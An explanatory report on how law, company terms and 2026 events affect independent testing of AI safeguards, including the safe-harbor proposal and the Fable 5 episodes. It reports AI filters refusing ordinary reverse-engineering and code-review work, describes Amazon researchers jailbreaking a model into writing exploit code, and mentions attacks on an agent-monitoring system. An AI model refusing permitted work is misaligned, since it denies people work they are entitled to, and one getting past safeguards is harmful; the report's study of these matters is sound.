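Supporters had evidence that companies obstruct research. One study of jailbreaks left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because Baidu, Ernie's developer, suspended the researchers' accounts after repeated attempts. The image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. Its terms of service now included a threat of legal action against users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property. Southen opened two more accounts and lost them and the subscription fees, but he finished the project.

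The Register replied that neither case involved section 1201. The first group never indicated that fear of the statute had stopped them, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened Southen with it. Other researchers had tested ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without any reported trouble.

Published studies are weak evidence that the law doesn't deter research, because they come from researchers who weren't deterred and reveal little about projects that people abandoned or never started. The Register of Copyrights allowed that supporters didn't necessarily need examples of threatened lawsuits, but she counted the lack of any concrete example heavily against them. Her better argument was that a claim under section 1201 would probably fail, so researchers had little objective reason to fear one. That argument carries less weight for researchers who can't afford to defend themselves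 in court.

NTIA, by contrast, supported an exemption. It gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. It also pointed out that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so the risk of violating section 1201 still matters to researchers who already risk breaking a user agreement. The agencies mostly agreed on the law itself. NTIA also thought that creating new accounts and getting around rate limits fell outside the statute. But it believed that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the developer had trained the model not to reveal would be circumventing an access control.

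The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, played down the disagreement. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that she told journalists NTIA tends to look at policy, while the Office looks at what section 1201 authorises it to do. The Register also had practical objections. She was reluctant to authorise circumvention on servers that researchers had no legal right to use, and noted that large volumes of AI requests could impose real costs on the companies running those servers. She also thought an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

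The Librarian adopted all of the Register's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

### Why supporters called it a partial win

The supporters had lost the petition but gained a favourable reading of the law. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took that view in its title, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought researchers threatened under section 1201 might now have grounds to call the threat bogus. The court decisions on logins and blocked addresses that the Register cited weren't about chatbots. A cautious university lawyer could now also point to several pages in which the government's copyright experts applied the statute to AI safeguards.

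Still, the Center overstated the result when it wrote that the Office had clarified that these techniques don't violate the statute. The Register mostly concluded that the techniques were unlikely to violate it, based on a record she repeatedly called thin. Her analysis can persuade a court but doesn't bind one, whereas an exemption would have been a regulation that a researcher could invoke as a defence.

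The ruling also left open the gap that had prompted the petition. As a fallback, NTIA had proposed that the Office read the existing security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research, reasoning that biased or infringing output might itself be a security flaw. The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the required process. The Center warned that someone who breaks encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security probably still violates section 1201.

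For most chatbot testing, though, the refusal drew attention to the right obstacle. If companies' terms and account suspensions are what stop researchers, the remedy has to come from Congress, other agencies or the companies themselves, some of which have voluntarily promised not to sue.

### The 2027 cycle

The next proceeding is already under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives August 24, 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On October 28, the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) were among those who asked for its renewal, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

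The Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, and the disputed medical exemption, into ten classes. Its summary of the proceeding names only Class 8, on repair, and doesn't show whether any of the ten covers AI research. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

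A new petition on AI research would need better evidence than the last one. It would help to have a letter in which a developer cited section 1201, or a record of a university's lawyers stopping a project because of that section. Evidence of more bans would add little, since the Register has already accepted that bans obstruct research and found that an exemption wouldn't prevent them.

### One test under four laws

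Suppose a researcher pays for a chatbot account, sends 1,000 requests that the company's terms prohibit, and publishes the percentage that the chatbot answered. Under the Register's reasoning, section 1201 probably doesn't prohibit any of this. The researcher logs in with a valid password, the chatbot processes the requests as it would any others, and publishing the percentage doesn't circumvent anything.

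The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and some victims can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a Georgia police sergeant didn't violate the act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted parts for a forbidden purpose.

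The researcher with a paid account seems to be in the same position as the sergeant. But the court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. The risk is much greater if the researcher opens a new account after the company bans them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. So opening a second account, which the Register considered harmless under section 1201, could be the researcher's riskiest step under the hacking law.

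Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They also should not base a charge of exceeding authorised access solely on a breach of a public website's terms. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Its definition also has the same gap as copyright law, in that it may not cover research on a chatbot that gives racist answers, because the chatbot may have no security flaw. The Center reported after the 2024 ruling that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

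Contract law applies to the researcher most directly. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms, so sending requests that those terms forbid is a breach. The company can usually close the account without going to court. Winning damages is harder, because the company generally has to prove a loss, and 1,000 requests on a paid account cost it very little. Its larger loss is likely to be reputational, but a claim for that starts to resemble a claim against the publication, which has strong constitutional protection in the United States. Even a weak lawsuit can be ruinous for the person defending it. The social network X included a contract claim when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, in 2023.

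The legal position is very different when a researcher tests whether a chatbot will generate sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. It has no general exception for research. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a defence to a possession charge, but a study couldn't rely on it. Every failure of the safeguard would create another illegal image, and even an unsuccessful request could be evidence of an attempted crime. The researcher would still risk prosecution despite good intentions and a promise from the developer not to sue.

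The same problem restricts developers' testing of their own models before release. Making such an image is also an offence in Britain, where the government proposed a partial solution in November 2025. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. An academic or journalist without that authorisation would still risk prosecution for running the same test.

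## The 2024 safe-harbor proposal and what followed

Even if the Copyright Office had granted the exemption, AI companies could still have closed researchers' accounts. Seven months before the ruling, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test released systems in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Most of the 23 authors were academics, but one was Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned.

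The proposal came out on March 5, 2024, with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates later signed. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quoted the letter's two requests. The first was a legal safe harbor for research that follows established rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. The second was "more equitable access", with independent reviewers assessing researchers' applications so that companies would no longer choose their own evaluators.

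Many of the companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But their terms of service still prohibited much of the testing that would find them, as Klyman, Longpre and colleagues pointed out in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

### What seven companies allowed in early 2024

All seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed had a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Violating this policy also violates the terms of service. The table shows what protection a researcher could rely on.

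| Company | Protection for research | Gave reasons for blocking a request? | Appeals process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from late January 2024, some research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
| Google | Security research according to the paper's main text, none according to its appendix | Some | None found |
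| Cohere | Permission to stress-test, but no legal promise | No | None found |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Security research here means looking for traditional weaknesses, such as a way into someone else's account. Someone who got a chatbot to write hate speech or give weapons advice was mostly unprotected. Cohere came closest to permitting such tests outright, allowing deliberate attacks on its API if the tester immediately reported any prohibited output and used it only to document the attack responsibly.

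Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, and Midjourney had done so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what the researchers did or why they lost access. They describe only Southen's case. They add that lost subscriptions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that companies may block the credit card and email address as well as the account.

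### The two promises

Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to bring a claim under section 1201 and agrees to treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also waives any of its own terms that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith.

The letter describes this as a promise to "indemnify" researchers, which usually means covering their losses, but the draft commitment doesn't offer to pay anyone's legal bills. It also can't protect researchers from prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for testing whether models generate illegal content.

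The technical safe harbor is a company's promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. The company may not restrict research because the results could hurt its interests. It must offer an access programme with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it closed wrongly.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to identify the researchers. One is for companies to let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

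In the other, researchers register a project before they start, giving their names, API key, institution, timetable and the prohibited topics they plan to test. When the company's software flags an account, staff check it against the register. They can suspend an unregistered account as usual. If the account is registered, they consider whether the institution is recognised, whether the violations match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If they still suspend the account, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

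In return, researchers would have duties much like those in software security. They must test only the systems the company has put in scope and report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal. They may not disrupt the service or deliberately access other people's data. If they come across such data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

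Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question, which allowed them to withdraw protection from research they disliked. Under the proposal, protection would depend on whether the researcher had followed the published rules, which a court would decide afterwards in a lawsuit. This is fairer, but researchers who need a court to confirm their protection will already have had to pay for a lawyer.

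Registration has two weaknesses that the proposal doesn't address. First, a requirement to belong to a recognised institution might well have excluded Southen, an artist and the proposal's best-documented victim of suspensions. Second, the company would know which accounts belong to testers and could apply stricter safeguards to them than to other accounts, which outsiders would struggle to notice. To detect this, researchers would have to repeat some tests from ordinary accounts, which the safe harbor wouldn't cover unless the rules allowed for it.

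### Whether the fear of bans suppresses research

The case for a safe harbor begins with the claim that researchers avoid useful work because they fear losing access. Longpre and co-authors based this claim largely on informal conversations with each other and with colleagues. Researchers said they waited to see what happened to whoever went first, and chose milder tests, such as text instead of images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some people worry that testing a company will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

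One objection to a safe harbor is that plenty of this research already exists. The proposal cites dozens of studies of jailbreaks and other flaws, and concedes that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply that much of the published work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That is plausible, because a well-connected researcher can ask a contact to restore a closed account. But the memo gives no figures for either group.

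The models researchers choose to test offer a little indirect evidence that fear of suspension deters research. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama. Researchers can download Llama and attack it on their own computers, where nobody can suspend them, which may explain its popularity. They may also choose it because it is convenient.

A better test would be to count the adversarial studies of each company's models before and after January 2024, when OpenAI widened its safe harbor and most of its rivals did not. If studies of OpenAI's models increased faster than studies of its rivals' models, this would suggest that protection matters, although OpenAI's growing popularity would complicate the comparison. There is good reason to believe that suspensions happen and that some researchers plan around them, but not yet to believe any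 particular estimate of how much research is lost.

### Whether company access programmes are enough

Companies can reply that serious researchers should apply for access. OpenAI has for years run a Researcher Access Program, which subsidises API use for successful applicants. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a separate OpenAI network of vetted outside testers, whom the company commissions for particular jobs, some for only five to ten hours a year.

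The company under examination decides who gets in. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and that some applicants never heard back. The lack of replies may be partly due to backlogs, and OpenAI says it contacts only the people it selects. Some programmes also restrict what participants can say. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get past its biological safeguards, but admitted testers only by invitation or application and put every prompt and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. Such a programme may well help OpenAI fix its safeguards, but it doesn't inform the public about them.

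The strongest argument for company programmes is that they can offer access that a safe harbor can't. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous testing often requires a version of the model that doesn't change during the study, and sometimes access to its internal calculations. Protecting an ordinary account provides neither. They argue that broader participation still requires a safe harbor, whatever extra access companies also grant.

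This is reasonable, and the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The proposal's first suggestion for a technical safe harbor is also an access programme, but run by a university or nonprofit instead of the developer. So the objection is mainly to companies choosing their own examiners. An outside body would remove much of that conflict of interest, as long as the company didn't choose that body too. To guard against this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, help select the partners.

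### Whether a safe harbor would shield malicious users

A criminal can also claim to be a researcher to seek the safe harbor's protection. According to a summary of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that protection depends entirely on obeying the law and the disclosure rules. Anyone who breaks them loses it, so the safe harbor does not help malicious users.

A safe harbor works well for lawsuits, which take place long after the event. It is harder to apply to account suspensions, which are meant to stop harm as it happens. Suspensions limit how many tries an attacker gets, which makes an imperfect filter much harder to beat. A promise not to suspend therefore removes that protection against every malicious user who manages to obtain the promise.

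Appeals alone wouldn't solve this. If a company closed 10,000 accounts, 20 of them belonging to genuine researchers, and 2% of the other users falsely claimed to be researchers, staff would have to pick out 20 honest appeals from about 220. Registration in advance helps a great deal, since few criminals will give their name, employer and plan before they start. The company can also leave its filters on, so that registered researchers keep their accounts but still get refusals. But stricter registration excludes more people like Southen.

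The memo to Congress goes too far when it asserts that safety testing adds no risk. It argues that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. They may, but a dangerous answer can still leak from a careless laboratory, and a published method can reach people who would never have found it themselves. Longpre and colleagues were more careful. They thought the benefits would outweigh the risk of misuse, accepted that others might disagree, and asked for more empirical work on the trade-off. A limited trial at one company would provide some, for example by comparing how often registered and ordinary accounts misuse the service and counting the new flaws that registered researchers report.

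### What followed between 2024 and 2026

The first response came before publication, when OpenAI saw an early draft and, in late January 2024, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues attribute the change to their draft, and the timing is consistent with that, but they still found it unclear which activities OpenAI meant to protect. Researchers can rarely point to a specific change that a developer made at their request. This change was to the rules for testing, however, and does not show whether any safeguard improved.

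By June 2024, Klyman and colleagues reported that several other companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. They wrote that some companies supported the idea, but that many legal teams saw little reason to accept a risk the law didn't require them to take.

In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues told policymakers that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. They based this mainly on the review of seven companies from a year earlier, with some updates, including that Anthropic had started paying for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. They also recommended that policymakers mandate safe harbors if companies wouldn't adopt them, and pointed out that the EU already required large social media platforms to accommodate independent research.

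The California frontier policy report of 2025 also backed a safe harbor for outside evaluators. This is weaker independent support than it might be, because Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the report and the original proposal.

The most concrete offer came from HackerOne, the bug bounty company that had supported the copyright petition. On January 20, 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues. The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls.

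HackerOne adopted much of what Longpre and colleagues had wanted, and it cites the memo to Congress among the recommendations it followed. HackerOne says its statement covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as conventional security flaws. Under the statement, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards, although HackerOne provides no arbitrator. The signs of bad faith it lists include withholding findings until someone pays and copying an AI system to build a competing product.

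The protection has two gaps. HackerOne lists no promise to keep accounts open, although an exemption from the terms would remove the usual reason for closing one. Adopting the statement also doesn't change which research a company's programme covers, so a company could display the safe-harbor badge while its bounty rules still excluded jailbreaks. Researchers would then have to work out whether the protection applied to them.

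A larger problem is that it's unclear whether any company has adopted the statement. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. CyberScoop didn't name any either, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to its request for comment. OpenAI has run its bounty through Bugcrowd, a rival platform, so it would need to make a similar promise elsewhere.

### What companies promise now

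OpenAI's written policies have become less welcoming to outside research. In early 2025, its usage policies prohibited circumventing safeguards, except in research that followed its publication policy. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" outright. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, still prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development and terrorism.

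OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and users can appeal enforcement decisions. The policies permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but the phrase appears in a passage about training competing models, so it probably doesn't override the ban on safety testing. An older page, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, still welcomes research on weaknesses and safety problems, but it also still refers to GPT-3, so a researcher would be unwise to rely on it.

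Security researchers have clearer rules. In answers for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it permits and encourages responsible red teaming by good-faith security researchers through its bug bounty. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and asks researchers to keep the details private until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation. Unlike Project Zero, it sets no date after which they may publish anyway. The policy does not cover jailbreaks or other harmful outputs.

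OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The company pays for some flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as ways to trick an AI agent into harmful actions. It excludes jailbreaks from the public programme but invites researchers to apply to occasional private ones. It decides case by case whether to reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm. This gives researchers a better chance of being paid, but the announcement doesn't mention protecting them from suspension if OpenAI decides their testing was out of scope.

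Anthropic makes the same division in a version of its bounty rules on HackerOne. The bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow the policy are acting in good faith but keeps the final say, an arrangement HackerOne rejects in its own safe harbor. Anthropic also asks security researchers to coordinate the timing of publication and supports their right to publish, but it makes no comparable promise to people who study harmful outputs.

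Other large developers' policies are similar or worse. In the February 2025 review, Google and Meta had legal protections for security research but not for research on harmful outputs, and Meta kept sole discretion to decide what counted as good faith. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bans circumventing safety filters but allows Google to make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. Researchers can't know in advance whether Google will grant them an exception. The 2024 review didn't include xAI. In 2025, xAI's acceptable-use policy barred users from circumventing safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had xAI's permission.

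### Whether the law protects outside researchers

Recent US state laws on frontier AI do little to protect outside researchers. California's SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report them. It also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it doesn't stop a company from banning or suing an outsider over the testing that uncovered the problem. New York's RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, but these involve auditors who have the developer's cooperation, not researchers who test without asking.

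The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes protections close to those in the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their tests or findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, a shorter wait than in the 2024 proposal.

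The main limitation is who counts as an evaluator. The promise accompanies a commitment to give suitable evaluators free access to the most powerful models, and the company assesses applications under criteria it publishes. An academic who opens an ordinary account and starts testing without applying probably isn't covered. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

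The main frontier AI bills in Congress concentrate on official evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. An older proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, includes a safe harbor for research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues thought it would probably exclude the major AI platforms and asked Congress to add them. They also asked Congress to expand a Defense Department bug bounty for security vulnerabilities in AI models to cover unsafe behaviour too. They drafted statutory language for the bounty but not for the safe harbor, so they left Congress to answer the hardest question, who decides which researchers qualify.

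## Access granted and withdrawn in 2026

A promise not to suspend researchers matters because companies' terms of service give them grounds to do so. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But much of the change in researchers' access during 2026 came from automated filters, a paragraph in a system card and, in June, the US government, rather than from any company's terms.

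### What the providers' terms rule out

Davidson and colleagues collected the terms in November 2025 and found no changes by the time they submitted the study in January. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and checked the other companies' terms against that list. They sorted the clauses into 15 categories, such as weapons, fraud and child safety. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7.

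These counts are only a rough guide to strictness. The categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, so those two companies were bound to score well, and Google covered many categories with only a few clauses each. All five companies prohibit platform abuse, the category that matters for safeguard research. It commonly includes breaching a model's guardrails and getting around a ban. Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent research on how easily guardrails fail "would be prohibited despite its importance".

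Most of the other restrictions Davidson and colleagues describe affect people who use a chatbot as a research tool. OpenAI requires its approval for national security or intelligence work, which is a problem for researchers with military funding. Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to request that approval. OpenAI also forbids customers to use personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which could rule out some studies of online extremism. Anthropic's restrictions on inferring emotions could obstruct research on public sentiment. Rules against passing a chatbot off as a person cause trouble for psychologists, whose experiments often rely on deception.

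Davidson and colleagues say that terms typically become stricter over time, but their study can't show this because they examined the terms at only one point in time. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing", which appeared during 2025, is consistent with the pattern. Davidson and colleagues also didn't interview researchers, so they can't say how many projects the terms have stopped.

One proposal is a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic software licences, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. A university researcher who lost an account could then point to a contract. A hobbyist with no ethics board would gain little, and an automated filter could still flag a test that the contract allowed.

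### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic would weaken the model's answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the infrastructure for training one. The software developer Ready (2026) quoted the passage the same day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. To weaken an answer, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal computations or fine-tune a small part of the model. Users would get no notice of this, although they were told that an older model would answer when a request set off the cybersecurity or biology filters.

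Anthropic had publicly disclosed the limits in a document few customers would read, but wouldn't tell users when they received a weakened answer. It justified the limits by saying that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding them made it harder for rule-breakers to know when to rephrase, but honest users also couldn't distinguish a restricted answer from an ordinary mistake. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, worried that the line between frontier research and normal product development was already blurred.

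In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher working on openly available models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters but considered the hidden ones the damaging part. Anthropic gave way within about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company would make the limits visible and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop refusing such requests altogether.

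These limits targeted the building of AI models, so they didn't directly stop anyone from testing whether Fable would help with a weapon. The secrecy threatened safeguard research more than the restriction did. A tester who doesn't know that the developer is weakening answers may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability, and later mistake a change in the safeguard for a change in the model. Outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered the practice. The limits affected 0.03% of traffic, so someone who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would expect to trigger them 0.3 times, and would then have had to notice that an answer was worse than it should have been. The critics got a quick response, but they had learned of the problem from Anthropic's own disclosure, not from testing.

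### The June export order

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to selected partners for defensive security work, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

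The order followed a test of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to withdraw it. According to Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026), they argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while equivalent capabilities remained available elsewhere.

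The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after shutting it down.

This restriction impeded safeguard research more clearly than any other that year, because no member of the public could test Fable for those 19 days. Limiting access by nationality would also have caused problems for American laboratories with foreign staff or students. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that export controls can extend to foreign employees who use a model indirectly through their employer's internal tools.

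In response to the order, Anthropic also trained a classifier specifically to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is an unusually direct link between an outside finding and a new safeguard, but it is weak evidence that publishing research leads to safeguards, since the pressure came from the government. Amazon was also an unusual outsider because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, the group of partners that Anthropic offered Mythos to.

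It is harder to tell whether the safeguard improved. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic published no failure rate for new, similar requests. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but didn't say how much more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is reassuring about overall protection but doesn't measure the change.

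Anthropic defended the original safeguard by saying that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin, and said Amazon's technique had got some of them past the safeguard but nothing dangerous. This is plausible, given what weaker models could do. But outsiders can't see where the margin ends, so a developer could dismiss almost any bypass this way. Outside testers can best check such a claim as Anthropic did, by seeing whether a less capable public model will do the same thing without a jailbreak.

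The order may also change how developers treat researchers. If one narrow bypass can take a product off the market, a company has more reason to fix flaws quickly, but also to keep testers under confidentiality agreements.

### Reverse engineers and identity checks

Reverse engineering a product means working out how it functions, often by turning its compiled program back into readable code. In autumn 2026 a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this much easier by connecting the process to AI programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People used the tool to put new software on their televisions and revive gadgets whose makers had abandoned them. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Claude then began refusing to decompile programs and OpenAI restricted or closed some Codex users' accounts.

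VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first report of a Codex ban to October 12. On October 23, a user who had worked on Samsung televisions reported losing an account, at a cost of about $500, and said the work had never involved looking for vulnerabilities. On October 26, an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. A week later, another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after asking Codex to review the security of the developer's own code. As of November 10, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many accounts it had restricted or whether their owners would get them back.

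An overcautious filter is a more likely explanation for the blocks than Koebler's view that big AI companies were protecting other big companies from their customers. Reading a television's code to find out what it reports to its manufacturer looks much like reading it to find a way in. Matt Brown, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to try to break into their systems), found that every block he had seen matched the cybersecurity category. He thought AI companies set their filters strictly because they were under pressure not to help criminals.

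KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), a German report from November 11, also found no official ban at either company. It reports that when a classifier flags a Claude Code user's cybersecurity request to Fable or Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The session then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back.

People who do security work can apply for an exemption from Anthropic's filters through its Cyber Verification Program. A product engineer, writing in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), ran into the filters while trying to fix a flaw in a product of their own, and then read the programme's requirements. Applicants must provide an ID or passport, wait several business days, and give up any exemption from Anthropic's retention of customer data. The engineer instead fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, an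 open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

Anthropic has a serious reason for such checks. It says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and an applicant who has shown a passport is easier to hold responsible for misuse. The engineer's objection is also fair. Criminals can download a model with no safeguards, so some of the burden falls on defenders who would rather follow the rules.

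In every reported case, the people affected were using the models as tools, not testing AI safeguards, so the restrictions mainly impeded other work. But if a filter can wrongly flag a television owner as a criminal, a researcher who deliberately sends hundreds of hacking requests would probably fare worse. That researcher also couldn't call a ban a mistake, because OpenAI's policy prohibits unsolicited safety testing.

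Passing an identity check wouldn't help researchers much either, because an exempted account has looser filters than ordinary accounts and tests from it wouldn't measure the public safeguard. Researchers who use ordinary accounts must record which model gave each answer, or they may attribute an answer from Opus 4.8 to Fable. They also have to repeat their tests promptly, because the rules may change. Brown complained that the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", and was buying hardware to run open-weight models himself. If many researchers do the same, outsiders will know less about the safeguards that most people use.

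### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators whom a company lets inside can study things they couldn't see through a customer account. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually while they work in its offices.

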